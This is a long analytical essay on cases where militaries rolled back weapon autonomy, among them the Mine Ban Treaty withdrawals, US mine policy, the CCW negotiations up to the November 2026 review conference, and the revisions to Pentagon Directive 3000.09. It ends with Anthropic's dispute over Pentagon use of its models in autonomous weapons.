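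StrategyPage also reports that in 2020 South Korean soldiers tried to fire a remotely controlled machine gun at North Korean troops, but a "system problem" kept it from firing. The site then discusses Super aEgis II as if it were that gun. Remote control lets the operator decide whether to fire, but it also adds equipment that can fail, which was one of the Pentagon's worries about a link for LOCAAS.

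The Super aEgis II is barely a rollback, because customers asked for the change before they bought the gun. It still has an unsupervised mode, which a customer could turn on by changing a setting.

### The mine ban

Anti-personnel mines detonate without an operator and long predate computerized weapons. If they count as autonomous weapons, the treaty that bans them is by far the largest rollback on record. They are usually excluded because they are simple and stay in place, but as Scharre and Horowitz note, that reasoning holds only while the force that laid them keeps accurate records and controls the ground. Armies often fail to do either once a war moves on, and the mines then stay live for decades with nobody in charge of them.

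States agreed the text of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in Oslo in September 1997 and began signing it in Ottawa that December. It came into force on 1 March 1999. According to its preamble, states banned these mines because they were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and kept doing so for years after soldiers had laid them.

Article 2 of the Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A charge that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing someone approach falls outside that definition, even if the explosive and the metal fragments are identical. The treaty thus bans mines that explode without an operator but allows a version that a person sets off.

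Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined ground within ten, though they can request more time for clearance. More than 160 states have joined, and together they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Their armies had bought the weapon in bulk and trained with it for generations, so long use and sunk costs did not prevent the reversal. But Russia, China, India and the United States never joined, so the ban does not bind some of the countries with the largest armies.

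### Leaving the ban

The treaty's first withdrawals came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They cited the growing military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus, and the need for more freedom in choosing how to defend them. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave.

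Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the state gives formal notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The five had been members for between 13 and 22 years, and all promised to keep observing the law of war.

Article 20 also says that a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in the summer of 2025 it declared instead that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for. The drafters had tried to make the ban hold in wartime, when an army would most want to break it, but the rule worked better on states that were still at peace and could plan six months ahead.

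The withdrawals also support the idea that a deeper rollback is harder to undo. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. Leaving the treaty made mines legal for Finland again on a fixed date, but it has to make or buy new ones.

### American mine policy

The United States has never accepted the ban but has restricted its own mines several times. Bill Clinton declined to sign in 1997, mainly to keep mines for the defence of South Korea, and a year later set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. He also ordered that after 2010 the military stop using mines that stay live indefinitely, but allowed it to use self-destructing ones anywhere.

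Barack Obama's policy of September 2014 confined American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted this limit in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which was still bound by the Mine Ban Treaty. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, ordered an end to the restored limit.

A geographical limit set by presidential policy is easy to reverse, and this one changed with each party in power. Bush's limit on duration has lasted better. Trump's 2020 policy kept it, and officials said that the mines for Ukraine were also designed to go inert. Self-destruction took away very little that commanders valued, because they mostly want a minefield for the days or weeks of a battle. It shortened the time in which a mine could detonate without a human decision, but did not return that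 decision to a person.

### What the cases have in common

The table puts these cases beside the Patriot restriction of 2003, which moved the decision to fire up to the Air Force.

| Case | Who wanted it | What replaced the function | Depth | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASM | US Navy | Harpoon, then LRASM | Scrapped | Long-range attack is returning; the machine's role in it is unclear |
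| LOCAAS | Pentagon leaders | No direct successor | Never fielded, so restraint | Yes |
| Brimstone | RAF, under its rules of engagement | Laser guidance | Use forbidden | Until 2011, when the radar mode suited the target |
| Super aEgis II | Customers | An operator with a password | A setting | Apparently still normal in 2020 |
| Patriot | US commanders | Approval by the Air Force | Authority moved up | At least until 2017, on paper |
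| Mine ban | Campaigners and member governments | Hand-fired charges and other weapons | Scrapped | Yes for most; five states left |
| US limit on mines outside Korea | Obama, then Biden | Other weapons | Use forbidden | No; lifted twice |

In most of these cases, the force could do the job another way. The RAF had laser guidance, which other missiles already used, and the Navy had the Harpoon. IAI likewise gave the Harop a human operator. Patriot in 2003 is a partial exception, because the Air Force restricted the batteries without a substitute, though few missiles were coming at the time.

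The forces also depended little on what they gave up. The Navy had never used TASM in combat, and Brimstone had been in service for about two years when the RAF asked for the new seeker. Mines are the exception, since armies had relied on them for most of a century. But many of the governments that joined the mine ban in the late 1990s did not expect an invasion soon, so they could give up mines easily even after long use.

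Changes in the kind of war being fought explain many of the other reversals. Brimstone's radar suited a battle against Soviet tanks but became a liability among civilian traffic. Such changes can also undo a reversal, as happened when tanks reappeared in the Libyan desert and when Russia's neighbours concluded that they might have to hold a long land border. A reversal based on a judgement about the next war can last only while people still hold that judgement.

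Patriot is the only case in the table in which a target leaves just seconds to decide. Consistent with this, no navy is known to have given up its ships' automatic guns because it distrusted them.

These are few cases to generalise from. Five count as real rollbacks, or six with the retired torpedo mines. This excludes LOCAAS, which never entered service, and the sentry gun, whose buyers had never let it fire alone. All but the mine ban are American or British. Russia, China and Israel have either reversed less or published less, and outsiders cannot tell which. There is also no list of failed attempts, so it is impossible to work out how often a force that wants to reverse an expansion succeeds.

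These conditions are not sufficient for reversal either. Israel's Harpy kept its autonomous attack on radars, where an operator had little to add, although a substitute was available and few forces depended on it. With Brimstone and the sentry gun, a person looking at the target could learn something the sensor could not, and those were the cases in which users themselves asked for a person to decide.

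## Do older automatic weapons set the standard for human control?

The RAF and the buyers of the Korean sentry gun asked for a person to decide because they could see what a person would add. Officers who have worked with an automatic weapon for decades may never ask for this. Ingvild Bode, who studies war and international norms at the University of Southern Denmark, and Hendrik Huelss set out a theory based on this possibility in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018). Bode and Tom Watts applied it to air defence in a 2021 study.

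### The argument from practice

Bode and Watts define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. It need not be universal or written down, and can be what one group, such as air defence officers, regards as suitable in one setting. Diplomats try to create norms by debating a text that governments then promise to follow. Bode, Huelss and Watts think that norms also grow out of routine, roughly in this order:

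1. A force hands a task to a machine to solve a practical problem, such as missiles that arrive too fast.
2. Crews, manuals and export sales make the arrangement ordinary.
3. People come to see the operator's reduced role as the proper one, although nobody has argued for it in public.
4. Diplomats who later try to define human control take that role for granted, or leave the weapons out of the discussion.

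Bode and Watts believe older air defence systems have set the standard for human control. Some Second World War gunsights corrected for the target's movement, but a gunner still followed the aircraft and fired. Supersonic aircraft and missiles then left less time to respond, and operators increasingly supervised machines that did these tasks. Bode and Watts call the remaining control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed of the engagement, and their role has shrunk over the years. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 89 states that operate air defence systems.

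The argument matters because much now depends on the meaning of the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation, coined it in 2013 to start a discussion and left its meaning open. If practice has already settled that meaning, a treaty could require meaningful human control and still be satisfied by an operator at a console with a few seconds to press a stop button.

### What the 2021 study found

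Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range defences like Phalanx, eleven protect a wider area, as Patriot does, and six are mainly for stopping ballistic missiles. Each entry covers the system's users, targets, upgrades and automated functions.

Nobody can measure human control directly from public documents, so the catalogue uses two proxies: response time, which is the interval between detecting a target and firing at it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track and engage at once. Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, far more than a person could consider individually in that time.

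A catalogue of equipment reveals little about what operators do. For that, Bode and Watts turned to five shoot-downs in which inquiries and journalists had described the crew's part. These involved four systems:

- Aegis, in the destruction of Iran Air 655 in 1988.
- Patriot, in the two friendly-fire cases of 2003.
- Buk, a Russian-made missile system, in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people.
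- Tor-M1, another Russian system, in the destruction of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation left operators with less to do but made the remaining work harder. An operator who once aimed and fired now has to know how the software classifies objects, keep track of the airspace and notice the rare occasions when the computer is wrong. They think inquiries that blame "human error" overlook this.

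After the Iran Air disaster, the US Navy ran a seven-year research project on how people make decisions under stress, then redesigned the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts consider such responses tactical changes. They found no wider reassessment of whether forces should keep automating air defence, which they interpret as a sign that an unspoken norm had taken hold.

### How much the evidence supports

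The two stand-ins describe a machine's best advertised performance, which may be far from what its crew experiences. Patriot batteries in 2003 met so few missiles that their capacity to handle many targets at once hardly mattered. Response time doesn't explain all the failures either. The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes after he learned of a possible threat, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, by the British inquiry's estimate. Bode and Watts explain both cases better in their case studies, where they argue that people were formally in charge but did not understand what they were looking at. That supports their point about thin control, though it makes speed less central than the catalogue suggests.

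A bigger problem is that Bode and Watts chose these incidents because they were disasters and therefore well documented. When a sceptical operator stops an engagement in time, no inquiry follows, so the sample cannot show how often supervision works. Bode and Watts consider their cases representative of others, including the Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983. But a fighter pilot fired on that airliner under orders from the ground, which shows that people can misjudge an airliner without an automated missile system to mislead them.

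The study has no group of similar forces that kept air defence manual. The closest comparison is in the Iran Air case. The nearby frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, could see the same radar data through a link with the Vincennes, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Aegis may explain the difference, but the Vincennes was in the middle of a gunboat battle and the Sides apparently was not, so stress may explain more of it.

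Not every upgrade reduced the operator's role. Thales, the French maker of the short-range Crotale system, added an infrared camera that lets a person see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. This description comes from the company's advertising, but the camera plainly gives the operator information for judging the target. Bode and Watts themselves cite it as an example of the benefits of keeping a person in the loop.

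Their weakest step is to treat the lack of a rethink as evidence that policymakers understand the norm without stating it. Officers who had weighed automatic fire carefully and decided to keep it would look the same from outside as officers who had never thought about it. There is a good reason to keep it on Phalanx, since a missile leaves the crew only seconds to react. Some people also voiced concerns. Hawley warned the Army about Patriot in 1992, and Aegis operators told Montgomery that they distrusted its most automatic mode. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, complained that people supervising such defences had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

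Hawley's account of Patriot is good evidence that air defence crews and commanders have come to accept a small human role as normal. The record is much less favourable to Bode and Watts's claim that this acceptance spreads to other kinds of weapons. Britain has Phalanx, yet the RAF required a person to guide Brimstone in Afghanistan. American forces had used Phalanx and Aegis for decades when the Pentagon cancelled LOCAAS. Evidence of spreading would be a minister or general defending an autonomous attack drone by arguing that shipboard weapons already fire by themselves, and the 2021 study gives no such example.

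### Accepting Phalanx as a way of drawing a line

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have often accepted the older defences. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor inputs, including air defences. But in a 2020 guide to that treaty, the Campaign judged that Phalanx and the Israeli rocket defence Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they attack munitions rather than people, and a person can override them.

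This judgement can serve as a precedent for restricting autonomy rather than expanding it. If Phalanx is acceptable because it shoots at missiles close to a ship, the same reasoning rules out a drone that hunts people across a town. A rule based on this reasoning is also more likely to be adopted than one that would require navies to give up their last defence against missiles. On this reading, governments have learned from forty years of automatic guns which features make automation tolerable.

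Bode and Watts support the Campaign's call for a treaty and published their study with Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, so their disagreement with it is not partisan. It turns on how the parts of human control add up. The literature they draw on distinguishes three:

- limits in the design of the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack;
- limits on the conditions of use, such as where and for how long a crew may switch it on;
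- the quality of the human decision in a particular attack.

The Campaign accepted that tight limits on targets and conditions could make up for an operator deciding very little, but Bode and Watts think nothing can. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it.

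The Campaign has the better case when Phalanx is used against missiles. The human decision is meant to prevent hitting the wrong target, and the limits on Phalanx already reduce much of that risk in advance. An operator with six seconds could add little. But the exception depends on those limits not being loosened. Phalanx has fired on a warship's decoys and on a friendly aircraft, and its target list has grown to include boats and helicopters. The Campaign's reasons apply much less well to Patriot, which is also a defensive weapon but attacks aircraft at long range.

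A British answer to a parliamentary question can be read either way. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that in British operations a person assesses every target and "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". He added that in a very small number of cases "defensive anti-materiel systems" such as Phalanx acquire the target, but that a person still has to authorise the release.

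The minister drew the same line the Campaign later drew, around defensive weapons that attack objects. He presented them as an exception, not a model for other weapons. Yet his last assurance is hard to reconcile with an automatic gun. Either British crews approve each burst, or he was counting the decision to switch on automatic mode as authorisation for whatever the gun then fires at. If he meant the second, the meaning of "authorise" had quietly expanded to cover what the gun does, which is what Bode and Watts describe.

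### How the UN talks set older weapons aside

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. States can add protocols to the treaty that ban or restrict particular weapons. The expert group that has led the work is formally concerned with "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which suggests a focus on future weapons. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research observed in 2017 that the debate had not been about systems that had long been in service.

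Governments can also define autonomy in a way that excludes existing weapons. Britain's defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine then in service could do.

Bode and Watts argue that excluding older weapons from the talks allows a norm to survive without being debated. A more ordinary explanation is that states with ships to protect would not have joined talks where the use of Phalanx was in question. Both explanations can be true, and either way the diplomats lost a chance to learn from the weapons with the longest record of accidents.

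The talks produced little for years. When the CCW's five-yearly review conference met in 2021, it agreed only to keep talking, without a clear objective. According to Fortune (2021), the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. The mandate for 2024 to 2026 was more specific. Under it, the experts were to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), so they could write rules without deciding whether the rules would be law.

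### What the drafts say about them

The definition in the GGE on LAWS draft text of December 2025 would cover many older defences. It treats a weapon as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of the target, so an Aegis captain's doctrine statements would not by themselves take the ship's automatic mode out of scope. A weapon that only destroys objects also counts, so aiming at missiles would not exclude Phalanx. It is less clear whether having a supervisor who could step in but doesn't counts as "intervention by a human operator". The draft also allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, but does not name any.

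Another provision deals directly with gradual change. Under it, states should review any modification to an existing autonomous weapon that has a "significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects, to make sure it complies with the law of war. The 1999 version of Phalanx, which added boats and helicopters to the gun's targets, would surely have required review if the machine chose those targets. A series of small software updates might not, because the threshold applies to each change, not their combined effect. Governments would also review their own weapons, and they would test for legality, so a weapon could keep passing while its operator's role shrank.

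The draft also asked states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and to use them only against "military objects". This comes close to the line that the Campaign drew around Phalanx. It did not last. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) complained that the July draft had dropped the restriction and contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked for much the same two rules that it had proposed in 2021:

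- a ban on designing or using autonomous weapons so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" sets them off, or so that their target profile represents people;
- a limit on all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The words about presence, proximity and contact match the definition in the Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC explains the limit on objects with the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

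If governments adopted them, these rules would leave most older weapons alone. Phalanx could still shoot at missiles and the Harpy could still attack military radars. Without human control, however, a sentry gun could not fire on people, and a ship's gun could not pick out small boats unless the boats were military by nature. The rules would therefore turn the limits that have made the old defences tolerable into legal limits on new ones, which is the best available answer to the worry about precedent.

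The experts adopted their final report by consensus at a session that ended early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed that the report kept a definition, the principle that lawful use requires human judgement and control, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the experts removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of war.

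Two of these cuts are relevant to the older systems. Phalanx's designers settled most of its logic decades ago, so rules that apply only to use cover little more than the decision to switch it on. Predictability and explainability were the closest the text came to Bode and Watts's condition that operators should understand how a weapon chooses its targets.

### The November 2026 review conference

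By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be binding or non-binding. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

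This vote is a rough check on the argument from practice. The UN has 193 members, and at most 30 did not vote in favour. Even if all 30 have air defences, at least roughly two-thirds of the 89 states in the 2017 count must have voted for negotiations. Long use of automatic defences has evidently not made most of their owners hostile to rules. Bode and Watts could reply that a government can safely vote for rules if it expects its own air defences to be exempt, and we cannot tell from the vote whether governments expected this.

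Before the conference, seven states from several regions wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol. The choice of a protocol mattered because a CCW protocol binds the states that accept it.

The main positions at the conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, were these:

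- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms. Before the meeting it had sought a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which was summarising a Reuters report.
- **Russia** raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. It had earlier insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.
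- **The states seeking a treaty**, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the drafters of the laws of war had not had automated targeting in mind.
- **The ICRC** wanted negotiations on a binding instrument to begin in 2027, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on the third day, warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

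The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts all 98 states as supporters in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST, a legal news service, describes them as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument.

The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not decide the outcome. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The JURIST report also quotes the ICRC's regret that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

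Thöni has a point, because the task has moved from open-ended talk in 2021 to formulating elements and now to drafting an instrument. But each mandate has also left the question of legal force for later. The reported American and Russian objections rest on the claim that existing law is enough, not on older weapons, and that claim would be just as useful to a government without the Phalanx. So the precedent of air defence seems to have influenced what the diplomats chose to examine more than why some states blocked a treaty mandate.

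The experts will have to decide whether and on what grounds to exempt older systems. An exemption for defensive weapons that fire at missiles and rockets would keep the distinction the Campaign drew in 2020. An exemption for anything already in service would reward whoever fields autonomous weapons, including drones that choose their own targets, before the rules take effect.

Any determined state can block the final decision too. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. Governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one outside the convention, but the largest military powers did not join the ban.

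## Have military rules on autonomy loosened step by step?

Until the UN talks produce an instrument, national rules are the main limit, apart from the general law of war, on how much a military may delegate to machines. If autonomy grows in small steps that are never reversed, those rules should loosen with each revision. The United States is the best place to check this. In November 2012 it became the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons, as Gubrud (2012) noted in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon reissued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023, so readers can compare the two texts.

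### What the 2012 text required

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version of the directive. Its central rule requires the Department of Defense to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Both a soldier who approves each shot and an Aegis captain who approves firing conditions weeks before an attack could arguably meet the rule.

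The rule came with a procedure called senior review, in which the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development began and again before troops received it. At the first stage they checked the design, the safeguards, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second they checked the test results, the training and a completed legal review. They also had to be satisfied that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its operator intended, and would stop or ask for instructions if it could not. Commanders in the field needed the same approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that required review.

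Three groups of weapons were exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a person has chosen.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, as long as they do not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

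The second exemption fits Phalanx and the automatic mode of Aegis, and it seems to fit Patriot's automatic mode too. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, counts crewed aircraft among the objects that these weapons may attack. By the same reasoning, the military could let a ship's gun choose which boats to fire at during a massed attack without seeking senior review. An American version of the Harpy would have needed approval at both stages because it attacks radars without human supervision. The directive did not cover mines or cyber weapons.

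In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could also jointly ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive every review requirement except the legal review.

### Neither a ban nor a person in the loop

Under the directive, an organisation that wants an autonomous weapon has to pass the review or qualify for an exemption, and it can go ahead if the senior officials approve. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, though people often describe it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it.

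The mistake dates from soon after the directive was issued. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) described the directive as allowing only non-lethal autonomous weapons for up to ten years unless senior officials waived the policy, and as recognising that a person should be in the loop for lethal decisions. The ten years probably came from a clause under which the directive would expire on 21 November 2022 if nobody renewed it. But the directive contained no ban, so its expiry would have ended the requirement for review. A version issued in May 2017, with changes that the Department of Defense described as administrative, no longer had an expiry date.

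Gubrud had concluded nearly the opposite a few days after the directive appeared. He saw in it a presumption that the United States would develop and use these weapons under certain guidelines. His reading fits the text better. Anyone who thinks the 2012 version required a person in the loop will wrongly see a dramatic retreat in 2023.

### What changed in 2023

The new version has 24 pages, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, published comments on the changes. The table lists the changes that matter most for the human role. Scharre does not discuss two of them, the rule on lost radio links and the legal exception to the waiver.

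| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" | The same words | None |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area | Tighter |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Technology and data | No rule on explaining them | Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain them | Tighter |
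| Weapons with several modes | Not spelled out | Any autonomous mode requires review, unless exempt | Clearer |
| Modified weapons | No test for when to repeat a review | New review if the weapon differs substantially from the approved one | Tighter |
| Claims to be exempt | No record needed | Officials must document the decision | Tighter |
| Defence of crewed sites | Weapon on the spot | Weapon may be elsewhere on a network | Looser |
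| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at objects | Looser |
| Armed drones that lose their radio link | Must not choose new targets | No such rule | Looser on paper |
| Waiver | Three officials ask together; legal review excepted | Any one of four may ask; no exception | Looser |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A particular formation, not a type of target | Clearer |

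The two new exemptions are the clearest expansions of autonomy. The old rule required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as people, so someone could walk over and shut it down in an emergency. A supervisor miles away can only shut it down over the network, which may be failing at the same time as the weapon. Scharre also noticed that the condition about sudden or massed attack does not apply when the weapon protects an uncrewed vehicle. A supervised gun on a crewless boat could therefore pick its own targets during a slow and minor threat without any senior official having approved it. The change has a practical reason, since a crewless boat has nobody aboard to stand beside the gun.

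The 2023 text dropped the 2012 rule on lost links, but the change matters less than it appears to. The 2012 rule required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a drone cut off from its operator would not select new targets. A weapon designed to do so lost its exemption and went to senior review. Under the 2023 text, a drone meant to take over when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it should still go to review. Without the explicit rule, however, that depends on how honestly a programme office describes what its drone is meant to do, and the self-steering drones in Ukraine show that the pressure for such a mode is strong.

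The Department of Defense's waiver clause no longer excludes legal review. But a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they buy or modify, and the waiver does not extend to that paragraph. The more important change is probably that one official can now request a waiver, whereas previously three had to agree.

The American rule on modified weapons, however, directly addresses the fear of gradual expansion. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have moved outside what officials originally approved. Because the comparison is with the approved weapon rather than last year's version, many small software updates can together require a new review. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 lacked this feature because its threshold applied to each change separately.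 But the American rule works only if the weapon was approved in the first place. Phalanx is exempt, so it could keep adding targets without a new review, provided the targets were objects and the use stayed defensive.

Without the definition of a "specific target group", the term could mean "all tanks of this model", and a munition searching a whole province could count as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous and skip the review. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the document.

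Critics and supporters described the new directive in similar terms. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it revised the policy without radically changing it, but considered both versions inadequate. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, thought that the Pentagon wanted to make autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the review. Breaking Defense found no major new limitations. A clear procedure makes approval easier to get, but it also makes it harder for people running a programme to claim they didn't know they needed approval, which had been a problem.

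### How often has anyone used the review?

Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed this in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. He also thought the directive had established a commitment to human judgement.

A decade without a review could mean that the requirement deterred the armed services from proposing such weapons, that everything they wanted was exempt, or that some projects that needed review never got one. Scharre's comments make the last possibility hard to dismiss. The old acquisition process did not prompt officials to ask whether a weapon needed review, and it was unclear where to go to start one. The 2023 version added the documentation rule and a working group to advise them.

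Outsiders cannot tell whether this has worked. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the process, and its *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Waivers are just as obscure, which explains U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision to require in federal law that the defence secretary report them.

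This secrecy limits what the texts can show. The clauses tightened in 2023 changed little in practice if officials approved every weapon they reviewed, but if they rejected several, the review has been stricter than its critics believe.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the latest version available for comparison.

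The order asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it does not name a clause to remove. But it also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review at two stages is an obvious candidate for removal. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how a faster process would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June.

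The debate over the rewrite is partly about definitions. In July, Just Security published an argument that the existing definitions need an update, not an overhaul. A drone swarm that arrives after the tanks have scattered is still hard to classify, because the directive doesn't say how long a person's choice of target group remains valid or how far apart the targets can be and still count as one group. A generous reading would exempt the swarm from senior review.

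The 2023 text excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends a list of targets for an officer to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the timing of the order worried congressional Democrats, as it came while the Pentagon was using AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. Gallego's questions covered target-recommendation software as well as weapons.

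Officials can also speed up the use of autonomous weapons without changing the directive. In November, Hegseth told commanders to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Defences that shoot at drones are already largely exempt from senior review, and the memo still requires legal reviews. However, it shifts the burden of justification onto officers who refuse requests, because their refusals are now recorded. Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

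Congress has been moving partly in the other direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The department would have to log failures and near misses. The Republican majority accepted this language, which came largely from Democratic senators. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the test office that would enforce the standards faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

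The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a firmer rule, a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to urgent defence. A number is easier to enforce than the word "appropriate", but five seconds is short. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had far longer to decide.

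### Can a supplier hold the line?

The Pentagon increasingly buys its AI from companies that write their own terms of use, and in 2026 one of them tried to keep a limit that the directive does not contain. Early that year the department adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion. By 9 March Anthropic was suing the administration, according to a news report that ARI cites.

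American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic's term would have been stricter than the government's rule. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the limits on autonomous weapons to the law and to a directive that its customer can rewrite.

The term was also narrower than it might seem. ARI cites press reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran as part of Maven, a system that finds possible targets and passes them to people. Because a person still decides, at least formally, a limit on fully autonomous weapons would not apply to this use, even if analysts have too little time to check the targets they approve.

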